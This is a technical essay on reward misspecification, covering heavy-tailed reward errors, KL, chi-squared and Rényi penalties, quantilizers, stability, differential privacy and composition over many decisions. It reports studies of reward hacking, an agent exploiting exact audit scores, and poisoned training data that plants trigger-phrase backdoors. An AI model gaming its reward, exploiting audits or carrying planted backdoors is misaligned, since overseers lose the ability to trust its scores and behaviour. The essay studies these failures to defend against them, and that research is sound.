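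Newer reward models also look light-tailed on ordinary answers. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examines the scores Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B gave to a small model's solutions to competition math problems. The overall distributions were irregular, but the top 20% of scores fit a normal curve in all nine additional cases.

The same reward model behaves differently under attack. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to produce token sequences that Skywork overrates, using an attack that can find nonsense with very high scores. With a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores became clearly heavier than a normal distribution's. This doesn't establish the theorem's condition, which concerns scores under the base policy, because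 these scores came from the trained attacker. But it does show that a normal curve fitted to the scores of ordinary answers is a poor guide to the scores of answers that optimization can reach.

### What three constraints control

The error of action a, e(a), is its score minus its true reward, and w(a) is the ratio π(a)/π0(a). The new policy's average error is Σ π0(a) w(a) e(a). Each way of limiting w requires a different assumption about the errors.

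**A ratio cap needs a finite mean.** If w never exceeds C, then

average error ≤ C × Σ π0(a) |e(a)|.

**A chi-squared limit needs a finite variance.** The chi-squared divergence χ² is the variance of w under the base policy. Subtracting the base policy's average error ē leaves Σ π0(a) (w(a) − 1)(e(a) − ē). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the standard deviation of w times the standard deviation σ of the errors, so

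average error ≤ ē + √χ² × σ.

**A KL limit needs light tails.** The argument from Jensen's inequality that gave the adversarial guarantee for KL-regularized training also gives, for any positive s,

average error ≤ [KL + ln Σ π0(a) e^(s × e(a))] / s.

The sum is finite for some s only if overestimates are light-tailed. Otherwise the bound is infinite, and the construction above shows that no better proof could give a finite one.

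The opening example has only one large error, so all these quantities are finite, but they differ greatly in size:

| Constraint | What has to be finite under the base policy | Most error the overrated action can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio cap of 100 | Mean error | About 100 points |
| Chi-squared divergence of 0.08 | Variance of the errors | About 280 points |
| KL divergence of 0.08 | Average of e^(s × error) for some s > 0 | About 10,000 points |

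If the probability of an error above x falls like 1/x^1.5, errors have a finite mean but infinite variance, so only the ratio cap gives a guarantee. If it falls like 1/x³, the chi-squared limit also gives one. The ratio cap is not always the strictest of these limits, since a cap of 100 allows a KL divergence as high as 4.6. It lets the policy move a long way among ordinary answers while preventing any rare answer from becoming common.

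All three constraints are Rényi divergences, a family indexed by an order α. KL divergence is the case α = 1, the logarithm of 1 + χ² is the case α = 2, and the maximum divergence is the limit as α goes to infinity. For orders above 1, the average of |error|^(α/(α − 1)) must be finite.

### Why a quantilizer can stay safe and gain nothing

Sampling from the top fraction q of the base policy is the same as conditioning on a score above a threshold that rises as q shrinks. Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues assumes that errors are independent of quality and heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense than before, and that quality has a much lighter tail than the errors. Under these assumptions, the average quality of the selected answers returns to the base policy's average as the threshold rises.

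In the proof, an answer can reach a very high score through outstanding quality, an enormous error, or a combination of fairly high quality and a fairly large error. Outstanding quality is much rarer than an enormous error, and the combination is also less likely, so most answers that pass the score threshold have ordinary quality and an enormous error. Among these, a slightly worse answer needs only a slightly larger error to pass, which is almost as likely, so the threshold barely favours the better answers.

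A simple case shows how quickly the gain disappears. Let quality be spread evenly from 0 to 1, and let an independent error exceed x with probability 1/(1 + x)³. The exact averages are:

| q | Mean score | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | 6.5 | 0.55 |
| 0.0001 | 32 | 0.51 |

The harm bound holds in every row, but it loosens as q shrinks. At q = 0.0001, expected harm could be up to 10,000 times the base policy's, while the gain in quality is about 0.01. The best q here is about 0.4, far milder than the settings that worked well when only one score in 10,000 was wrong. If the errors were normally distributed, mean quality would instead approach 1 as q shrank.

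### Chi-squared penalties

One proposed replacement for the KL penalty is a chi-squared penalty with weight β. In the resulting policy, w(a) is zero up to a threshold score and then increases linearly, rather than growing exponentially with the score as it does under the KL penalty.

In the example with 10,000 answers, a policy with a chi-squared penalty (β = 0.0001) gives the corrupted answer 1% of the time and has a mean score of 0.993. If the corrupted score rises from 1 to 1.1, that probability rises to about 6%, compared with more than 99% for the KL-regularized policy that also started at 1%. But the chi-squared penalty doesn't cap the probability, and a corrupted score of 3 is enough to make the policy give that answer every time.

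*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds a chi-squared penalty to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO infers the reward of an answer from ln w. The modified method, χPO, uses w + ln w instead, a one-line change. If true rewards lie between 0 and R, the largest ratio w under the ideal policy is at most on the order of 1 + R/β, whereas a KL penalty allows e^(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.01, these limits are about 100 and about 10^43.

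Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example in which the base policy gives a safe answer, with reward 0.5, half the time. A good answer with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0 are so rare that the human comparisons may include neither, and the learned reward may confuse the two. When it does, with 10,000 comparisons and β = 0.01, DPO gives the bad answer almost every time, while χPO gives it less than 1% of the time. Raising β to 0.1 would prevent DPO's failure here, but they also construct a harder case in which no β works well for DPO.

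They also trained a language model of about a billion parameters to summarize posts. GPT-4o judged how often its summaries beat a baseline:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The two methods performed about equally at their best settings, but a poor choice of β or too much training did far less damage to χPO. Part of this advantage comes from a stronger penalty, since χPO stayed much closer to the base policy at the same β. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends the method to private and corrupted preference data.

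Zhang, Li and colleagues tested the heavy-tailed case more directly. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on rewards raised to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping the original signs. This preserves the ranking of answers but makes the tail much heavier. With a KL penalty, the training reward kept rising, but a stronger reward model's rating rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, that rating levelled off instead of collapsing. In the attack on Skywork, orders 2 and 4 also prevented the later decline in a separate reward model's rating.

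These results support the theory, with two reservations. Each test used another reward model as the judge instead of people. All runs also used β = 1, and Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so the higher orders also imposed a stronger penalty.

Stronger penalties can also prevent real gains. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) drew up to 1,024 answers per prompt and chose among them with weights that rose either linearly with the score, as under a chi-squared penalty, or exponentially. With many samples, exponential weights often led to reward hacking. Linear weights avoided it, but results stopped improving early. A method that adjusted the weights for each prompt, based on how many answers scored near the maximum, did better than either.

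### Penalties on visited states

When an agent acts over many steps, small changes in its actions can lead to very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a controller for diabetes patients whose score includes the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin each time looks close to the base policy, but it pushes blood glucose far outside the healthy range. The paper therefore penalizes the chi-squared divergence between the distributions of states and actions that the trained policy and the base policy visit.

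The guarantee assumes a correlation r between score and true reward under the base policy. True reward improves whenever the average score rises by more than √((1 − r²) × χ²) standard deviations. For r = 0.9 and χ² = 1, the guarantee requires a rise of more than about 0.44 standard deviations.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

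| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on visited states and actions | Chi-squared on visited states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

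In glucose control, nearly all the improvement came from penalizing visited states instead of actions, and switching from KL to chi-squared added little. The switch mattered most in the tomato task, where a robot can stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalizing states is equivalent to penalizing actions. Chi-squared reached 16.94 in that setting and KL reached 16.81, a difference smaller than the spread between the KL runs.

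The table uses the best penalty weight for each method, which a developer would have trouble finding without observing true reward. Moving a KL penalty from actions to states does not solve the heavy-tail problem, because the theorem of Kwa and colleagues applies to states as well. Liu and colleagues consider the chi-squared method's worst-case guarantee weak. They report that their own adversarial training gave better worst-case results in five environments, though it optimizes worst-case reward.

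### Would bounded rewards solve the problem?

Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. Any reward model with a limited input length has finitely many inputs, so its scores always have a maximum, but the protection depends on how large that maximum is. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation to √(KL/2), so a KL divergence of 0.08 can add at most 0.2 to the average error if errors lie between 0 and 1, but up to 200,000 if they can reach a million.

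The bound has to apply to each score. If a developer bounds only the average score, for example by passing it through a function that levels off, the agent can get nearly the maximum from a few enormous errors. This requires almost no KL divergence, so near-optimal policies would be no better than the base policy.

The way scores are bounded also matters for a quantilizer. A smooth function that squeezes all scores into a fixed range preserves their ranking, so the quantilizer makes the same choices as before. Clipping can change those choices because it creates ties. In the example with evenly spread quality, clipping scores at 1 ties 37.5% of answers for the top score. If the quantilizer samples among them in proportion to their base probabilities, its mean quality stays at 0.67 however small q gets, instead of falling back toward 0.5.

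Bounding rewards also discards information. This is harmless in some tasks, such as Atari games, where researchers routinely clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. But a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards gets the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one. Kwa and colleagues use this example to argue that clipping can itself make a reward wrong.

Clipping the reward model's scores also leaves its error unbounded if real losses are unbounded. Suppose the base policy makes a certain trade one time in a million, and the trade loses a million points but has a clipped score of 1. Even after clipping, the reward model overrates the trade by about a million points. If other scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, KL-regularized training at β = 0.01 makes the trade about 100 times as likely, which raises its expected loss from 1 point to 100. The trade changes the average clipped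 score by at most about 0.0001, so the loss would barely show in the reward.

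## Algorithmic stability: noisy, poisoned and uniformly biased labels

The methods so far accept that the reward model is faulty and limit the effect of its errors. Many of those errors come from the human labels. Raters misread answers, a few may lie, and most may share a preference that has little to do with quality. A learning method is algorithmically stable if its output changes little when one training example changes. Stability limits the effect of random mistakes and of a few dishonest raters, but it does not correct a preference that most raters share.

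### Why a stable method does about as well on new data

A loss measures how badly a trained model does on an example. For a reward model, an example may be one human comparison of two answers, and the loss is high when the model scores the rejected answer above the preferred one. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) defines a learning method as having uniform stability γ if removing any one example from any training set changes the loss on any possible example by at most γ. Replacing an example amounts to removing one and adding another, so it changes the loss by at most 2γ.

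To see why this matters, train model A on m examples. Then replace one of them with a fresh example z from the same source, and train model B on the altered set. For B, z is a training example, while for A it is new. Both training sets come from the same source, so B's loss on z is, on average, the same as A's loss on its own training examples. But A and B differ by only one replaced example, so their losses on z differ by at most 2γ. Therefore

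average loss on new data − average loss on training data ≤ 2γ.

This limits the average gap. For losses between 0 and 1, Bousquet and Elisseeff also prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap in a single training run is at most

2γ + (4mγ + 1) × √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

With 10,000 comparisons and γ = 0.0001, the gap is below about 0.06 in 95% of runs. With γ = 0.01, the formula gives a bound of 4.9, which is useless because no loss exceeds 1. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018) points out that the bound is useless in many common settings. Feldman and Vondrák removed nearly all of the excess in the bound in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (2019).

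A method that picks the model with the lowest training loss is usually unstable, because one example can change which model it picks. The extreme case is a deterministic yes-or-no classifier with a loss of 1 for each mistake. Its γ can only be 0 or 1, and 0 means the training data have no effect.

Randomizing allows values in between. Bousquet and Elisseeff consider a method that chooses a probability distribution over models by minimizing average loss plus λ times the KL divergence from a fixed starting distribution. The solution is the exponential mechanism, with models in place of actions and λ as the temperature. With m training examples and losses between 0 and M, its stability is at most M²/(λm), which is 0.001 for M = 1, λ = 0.1 and m = 10,000. A larger λ makes the method more stable but makes it fit the training data less closely.

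### Differential privacy implies stability

Suppose a learning method is ε-differentially private and losses lie between 0 and M. As with expected harm, changing one record can then raise the average loss on any fixed example by a factor of at most e^ε. The increase is therefore at most

(e^ε − 1) × M.

At ε = 0.1 and M = 1, the average gap between training data and new data is at most about 0.105.

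A stable method isn't necessarily differentially private. The average of 10,000 ratings between 0 and 1 is stable, because changing one rating moves it by at most 0.0001. But the exact average changes whenever one rating does, so publishing it is not differentially private. The difference matters when a later step can react to the last decimal places. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that several stable methods may be unstable as a whole if each one's output affects the next. Differentially private methods stay private when combined this way, though with a larger ε.

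### The reusable holdout

Analysts often set aside part of their data, called a holdout set, to check a model fitted to the rest. The first check is reliable, but if the analyst changes the model in response and checks again, the model starts to fit chance patterns in the holdout set too.

Dwork and colleagues demonstrated this on data with nothing to learn. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 examples, and each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label. The simulated analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and a magnitude of at least 0.01 in each, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. No classifier can be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new data of this kind, but this one was over 63% accurate on the holdout set.

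About 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass both tests by luck, with an average holdout correlation of about 0.015. Each one alone barely helps predict the label, but adding up 500 of them gives a signal of about 7.6 against noise with a standard deviation of about 22, which accounts for the 63% accuracy on the holdout labels.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, controls the analyst's access to the holdout set. For each question, it compares the results on the training and holdout sets. If they differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, it returns the training result, so the analyst learns only that the two are close. Otherwise, it returns the holdout result with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

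With a threshold of 0.04, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, and its reported accuracy was off by up to about 0.04. In a second test, 20 of the attributes had a weak real connection to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. A classifier using exactly those 20 would be about 61% accurate. The experiments used less noise than the proof requires, so they support the procedure but don't test the theorem.

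### A reward model consulted many times

Reward training has a similar structure, since the policy changes after each batch of scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes estimating the objective from data and then optimizing it adaptively, and compares the resulting shift to feedback loops in adaptive data analysis. The human labels correspond to the holdout set, and the policy can exploit chance patterns in them.

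*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) tested how much an agent can exploit scores alone. Over 8,000 queries, the agent proposed changes to a model and saw only the model's audit scores on 200 hidden examples. With exact scores, its result on the hidden examples exceeded its result on fresh ones by 3.24, about twice the 1.64 that the audit allows for. This happened in all 20 runs. Rounding the scores reduced the gap to zero. Using more hidden examples also helped. The agent succeeded in every run with up to 800 examples and in none with 3,200 or more.

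The parallel has two limits. The labels affect a policy only through the reward model, so if the developer fits that model with a differentially private method, further queries reveal nothing more about any one label. The developer can then protect the labels once instead of adding noise to every score.

The more serious limit is that the holdout guarantees apply only to new data from the same source, so they don't cover the unfamiliar answers that training moves the policy toward.

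### How selection bias grows with information

Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, summarizes the general principle: limiting the information that earlier stages of an analysis reveal limits the bias in later ones. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, give a formula for this. Suppose an agent has a noisy estimate φ_i of the true value μ_i of each option i. Each estimate is right on average, and its noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the agent picks option T, then

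|average of (φ_T − μ_T)| ≤ σ × √(2I).

Here I is the mutual information between the choice and the estimates, calculated with natural logarithms. It measures how much the noise in the estimates affects the choice. If the agent fixes its choice in advance, I is 0 and there is no bias. If 10,000 options are equally good and the agent takes the one with the highest estimate, the choice depends only on the noise. I is then ln 10,000, or about 9.2, and the bound is 4.3σ. For independent normal noise, the actual overestimate averages about 3.9σ.

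Russo and Zou also cover an agent that picks at random among the top-scoring options, which is what a quantilizer with a uniform base policy does. The information falls to ln(1/q), which gives:

| Choice among 10,000 equally good options | Bound on the average overestimate | Actual average for normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | 4.3σ | 3.9σ |
| Random among the top 100 (q = 0.01) | 3.0σ | 2.7σ |
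| Random among the top 1,000 (q = 0.1) | 2.1σ | 1.8σ |

Quantilizing at q = 0.01 therefore reduces the overestimate by only about 30%. In the running example, the same setting reduced the chance of choosing the corrupted answer from 100% to 1%. Randomizing helps less against ordinary noise because nearly all the top answers are overrated, so choosing a different one makes little difference.

The exponential mechanism limits the overestimate in another way. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) analyses a differentially private version of best-of-N. If errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average error of the selected answer grows without limit under ordinary best-of-N as the number of answers increases. Under the private version, it approaches σ²/β, where β sets the amount of noise. For σ = 0.1, this limit is 0.1 when β = 0.1 and 1 when β = 0.01. The second limit is ten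 standard deviations, which is too high to matter for any realistic number of answers.

True differences in quality between the options reduce the bias. If one answer is so good that it wins under almost any noise, the choice depends little on the noise, and I is close to 0. The bias is worst when the options are about equally good. Choosing by something unrelated to the noise also avoids the bias. For example, a developer could pick an answer with one reward model and estimate its quality with another fitted to separate labels. If the two models' errors are independent, the second estimate has no selection bias, though the answer is no better.

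Russo and Zou simulated how much accuracy is lost by randomizing when selecting 100 options from a set in which 1,000 had real value and about 100,000 had none. When the real values were at least four standard deviations above zero, random selection with exponential weights was about as accurate as taking the top 100 and had much less bias. For smaller values, random selection still had less bias but picked more worthless options.

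Their bound limits an average, so it allows rare but very bad outcomes. Suppose a choice made without looking at the data would turn out very badly one time in a million. According to Dwork and colleagues, one bit of mutual information could raise that probability to about 2.5%. They therefore use max-information, a worst-case measure. One bit of max-information can at most double the probability. Mutual information differs from max-information in the same way that KL divergence differs from the ratio cap. Differential privacy limits max-information too, but *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (2016) notes that the relaxed form with a small δ does so only when the records are independent.

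### Poisoned labels

Random mistakes mostly weaken a preference without reversing it. If 600 of 1,000 people prefer answers with a worked example and one label in ten flips at random, about 580 labels still favour the example. An attacker who flips 100 of the 600 can erase the preference. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) distinguishes annotation errors from strategic flips in this way.

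The table shows the limit of e^(kε) that Ma and colleagues proved for k altered records, with ε = 0.1. The last column shows the additional harm that the relaxed form of privacy allows if δ is one in a million and harm is at most 1.

| Altered records | Largest factor by which expected harm can grow | Additional harm allowed by δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.000001 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.000016 |
| 100 | 22,000 | 0.21 |

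If expected harm starts at 1 in 10,000, ten altered records can raise it to at most 2.7 in 10,000. With a hundred altered records, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. These are worst cases, and the attacks Ma and colleagues tried on two private learning methods did less damage than the theorem allows.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization* concerns only preference labels, but recent experiments suggest that a few hundred altered documents in a model's initial training text can also have large effects. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used altered documents to make models produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. For models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016%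 of the training text.

If a method's γ shrinks in proportion to 1/m, twenty times as much clean data makes each document's influence twenty times smaller. Souly and colleagues found instead that the effect depended on the number of altered documents rather than their share of the data, and the same was true in fine-tuning. Further training on clean data weakened the effect somewhat.

Adding clean data can even strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), training a model on 5,000 altered examples alone had no visible effect. After the researchers added 100,000 clean examples, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained a particular name. One record's effect can therefore depend heavily on the rest of the data, and checking suspicious records in isolation can miss it. Uniform stability and differential privacy cover such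 cases because their definitions apply to every possible training set, but this breadth also makes them hard to achieve.

Ordinary tests may not reveal poisoning. In *PoisonForge* (2026), ten altered examples, or 1% of a fine-tuning set, produced the attacker's intended behaviour 38.8% of the time on average across 12 models. Scores on standard benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of the original models'.

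Later training can reduce the effects of poisoned data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured how often models preferred the option that the altered training text promoted. For a model with 65 million parameters, altering 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of the training text raised this rate by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points. After instruction tuning, the increases fell to 1.8, 5.5 and 7.4 points. Larger models, with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, retained under 15% of the original effect.

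The evidence on preference labels is more mixed. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier work in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data embedded harmful hidden behaviour in models trained with DPO, and other work in which flipping 0.3% of labels was enough to manipulate a model. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites a log-linear relation, found using the PoisonBench benchmark, between the share of poisoned preferences and their effect. However, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues in which an attacker who can only add comparisons may need to add many.

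Protecting against a 0.3% attack through privacy alone would require a very large amount of data. In a set of 100,000 labels, 0.3% is 300 labels. To keep harm from growing by more than a factor of e, ε would have to be at most 1/300. If developers achieved this by randomizing the labels, the formula from Wu and colleagues implies that all 100,000 would be worth less than one clean label. Private methods that add noise later in training can be much more efficient, but they too need far more data at such a small ε.

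*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes removing the K preference pairs with the most influence on training, or giving them less weight. Neither requires adding noise. However, a correct label on a rare kind of answer can also have a lot of influence, so removing such pairs may discard some of the most informative labels.

### When most labels share the same bias

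Suppose 1,000 people each compare a long answer with a short one of equal quality, and 800 prefer the long one. The reward model estimates the advantage of length as ln 4, or about 1.39. With a KL penalty at β = 0.1, this advantage multiplies the odds of a long answer by 4^10, or about a million, so the trained model almost always gives long answers. Switching one vote changes those odds by about 6%, so the method is stable, even though it has learned to favor length that adds no quality.

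Collecting more labels from similar raters makes the estimate more precise but no closer to zero. A holdout set doesn't help either, because its labels contain the same preference. The stability bound compares the loss on old labels with the loss on new ones, and a bias that affects both equally creates no gap between them.

Such biases are common in practice. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that longer responses are over-represented among the responses people choose, and that training on human feedback greatly amplifies a slight skew toward length. Written scoring rubrics can also favor length. In one case the paper describes, 90.2% of the rubric's weight went to criteria that reward including something, and longer answers tended to meet more of them.

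Reward models also sometimes favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tested public reward models on prompts in which the user was mistaken, scoring 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found statistically significant sycophancy in all five reward models it tested, although the four newer ones did much better than the older one.

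Telling raters to avoid a bias may not keep it out of the reward model. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma judged answers according to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to those judgments still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The paper constrains the signs of the weights so that undesirable behaviours can never raise the score. The constraint works only for biases the developer has identified and can measure.

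Correcting a known bias can also cause new errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a test of two methods for reducing the influence of length. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but also made the reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. Some of those prompts probably needed a long answer. The labels record which answer people preferred but not why, so a developer needs other evidence to tell useful length from padding.

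## Many decisions in a row: how the guarantees weaken

An agent that trades shares, drives a car or holds a conversation makes many choices, and harm may depend on how those choices combine. A limit on each choice can then allow far more harm than it seems to.

Taylor illustrates this with two independent games. In each game, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that amount, while the base policy picks numbers uniformly. An agent that quantilizes each game separately with q = 1/8 always picks both numbers between 0.875 and 1. Under the base policy, both numbers fall in that range one time in 64. If harm occurs exactly when both numbers are in that range, the agent's expected harm is 64 times the base policy's.

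The agent could instead treat the pair of numbers as one action and quantilize once. The top eighth of pairs are those that add up to at least 1.5, and sampling from them causes at most 8 times the base harm. The average total falls from 1.875 to 1.67, almost entirely because the limit is stricter. Two separate choices with the same joint limit of 8 (q = 0.354 each) have an average total of 1.65.

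### When harm lies in the pattern

In a second example from Taylor, an AI decides every minute whether to buy or sell one Google share, and the base policy does each half the time. Another computer happens to record the decisions in a file, writing 0 for a purchase and 1 for a sale, and runs the file as a program after a million decisions. An agent could time its trades so that the file contains the code of a dangerous AI. No single trade would be more than twice as likely as under the base policy, but the base policy would produce that exact file with a probability of only 2^(−1,000,000).

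Separate quantilization is safe if harm is additive, meaning that each choice contributes its own amount of harm regardless of the others. In independent games, each choice does at most 1/q times its base harm, so the total is also at most 1/q times the base total. By this calculation, though, the trading agent is only twice as harmful as the base policy. Taylor notes that quantilizing each trade separately would not produce the dangerous file, but the example shows that a limit on additive harm does not rule out a policy that produces it.

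Taylor asked whether some assumption between these two extremes would permit separate choices. One candidate is that total harm is a sum of terms that each depend on at most m choices. By the same proof, separate quantilization in independent games then causes at most (1/q)^m times the base harm, however many choices there are. With q = 0.1 and m = 2, the limit is 100 times the base harm for both ten choices and ten thousand. In the trading example, m is a million, and nobody planned for the computer that records the trades, so a designer would need good reason to believe that m is small.

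Even when harm is additive, it can become likely over many decisions. Suppose an agent answers 100 prompts, each with 10,000 possible answers, one of which is corrupted and harmful. With q = 0.01, the agent has a 63% chance of giving at least one harmful answer, compared with 1% for the base policy.

### Ratio caps multiply

Suppose an agent makes T choices, and at each step no action is more than 1/q times as likely as under the base policy. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the joint ratio cap is

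(1/q)^T.

This holds even if later choices depend on earlier ones. For ten choices at q = 0.1, the joint cap is 10 billion. The agent always picks from the top tenth ten times in a row, which the base policy does only once in 10 billion attempts.

The table extends Taylor's game to ten numbers. A plan is a list of all ten, and the agent quantilizes over plans, treating each as a single action.

| Method | Joint ratio cap | Average score per number |
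|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1 | 0.50 |
| Ten separate choices, q = 0.79 | 10 | 0.60 |
| One plan, q = 0.1 | 10 | 0.66 |
| Ten separate choices, q = 0.1 | 10 billion | 0.95 |
| One plan, q = one in 10 billion | 10 billion | 0.96 |

Choosing the whole plan at once makes slightly better use of a given cap than making each decision separately. But a cap of 10 over ten decisions still leaves little room to improve on the base policy, because a random plan rarely has ten good numbers. If all ten decisions must be excellent, the guarantee about harmful patterns has to be very loose.

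Language models face this problem because they choose the hundreds of tokens in an answer one at a time. If each of 500 tokens can be at most 10% more likely than under the base policy, the whole answer can still become about 5 × 10^20 times as likely. To keep the whole answer at most 100 times as likely, a developer would have to limit the increase for each token to about 0.9%.

### Privacy losses add up

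Differential privacy weakens in the same way, but on the scale of ε. When one corrupted input can affect all T choices, the total is Tε, just as for T answers from one trained model. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, proves this and shows that no smaller total works in general. (If each choice relies on separate data, one bad record affects only one choice, and the total stays at ε.)

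The worst case is rare, however. In Steinke's example, a system publishes T counts with random noise added, and one person's data raise every count by 1. An outcome reaches the full factor of e^(Tε) only if the noise in every count is positive, which has probability 1/2^T. Usually some choices are more likely under one version of the data and some under the other, so their effects partly cancel. On average, each choice adds at most ε²/2 to the logarithm of the ratio, much less than ε when ε is small.

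If a small additional change δ in any probability is acceptable, the total is therefore at most

ε × √(2T × ln(1/δ)) + T × ε²/2.

*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) gives a slightly tighter formula, though it makes almost no difference for a thousand choices at ε = 0.1. The theorem also covers choices that each have their own δ, and the combined δ is nearly the sum of the individual values. A quantilizer with a 1% chance of choosing a corrupted answer has δ = 0.01 for that corruption. Over 100 choices that all include the same corrupted answer, δ grows to 0.63.

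Dong, Durfee and Rogers (2019) prove a better bound for the exponential mechanism in *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity*. They use the mechanism's bounded range, which is half as wide as the general definition of differential privacy allows. The table shows the total ε for a thousand choices, with δ set to one in a million. The factors in brackets are the most by which the probability of any sequence can change, apart from δ.

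| ε per choice | Simple sum | Steinke's tighter bound | Bound for the exponential mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 (22,000) | 1.7 (5.5) | 0.84 (2.3) |
| 0.1 | 100 (3 × 10^43) | 21.6 (2 × 10^9) | 9.6 (14,000) |

The tighter bounds make a thousand choices manageable at ε = 0.01, but not at ε = 0.1. With few choices and a large ε, the simple sum is the better bound. Ten choices at ε = 1 add up to 10, while Steinke's formula gives 21.6.

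Dong and colleagues also found that an adversary gains an advantage by choosing each exponential mechanism after seeing the earlier results. They compare the logarithm of the ratio to a random walk that the adversary wants to push past a threshold. When the walk has fallen behind, a bigger but less likely step becomes worth trying. They believe the advantage is small, and the bound in the table already allows for it. This case matters for agents because their earlier actions often determine which choices they face next.

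### One wrong reward, visited again and again

An agent that can return to the same state can collect the same wrong reward repeatedly. Everitt and colleagues study this with a model in which an agent moves between states, each with a true reward from 0 to 1. A corruption function converts each state's true reward into the reward the agent observes. In most states the two are equal. In a corrupt state they can differ by any amount, but the difference is the same on every visit, so averaging over visits doesn't remove it.

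More experience does not solve the problem either. Even after an agent has explored every state and settled on a favourite, the same observations could have come from a world where that favourite has the lowest possible true reward and the state that looked worst is the best. Two corrupt states are therefore enough to defeat both a maximizer and an agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence. When 25 states might be corrupt, either agent can lose 0.96 per step out of a maximum of 1.

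The agent can escape this trap if it can learn about a state's reward from elsewhere, for instance by asking a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. If at most two states are corrupt, five independent viewpoints on each state are enough, because a majority of them must be right.

Without such cross-checks, Everitt and colleagues rely on their quantilizing agent, which settles in one random state above a reward threshold t. (Their formulas use q for the number of corrupt states, which is unrelated to a quantilizer's fraction q.) Its regret bound comes from a simple count. If good states are plentiful, at least a share 1 − t of all states pass the threshold, so if a share s is corrupt, at most s/(1 − t) of those that pass are. The agent's average true reward is then at least

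t × (1 − s/(1 − t)),

which is largest at t = 1 − √s. For one corrupt state in 25, the best threshold is 0.8 and the guaranteed reward is 0.64 per step. Their gridworld has exactly this share of corrupt tiles, but most of its tiles have a reward of only 0.1. Good states are therefore not plentiful there, and the guarantee does not apply to their experiments.

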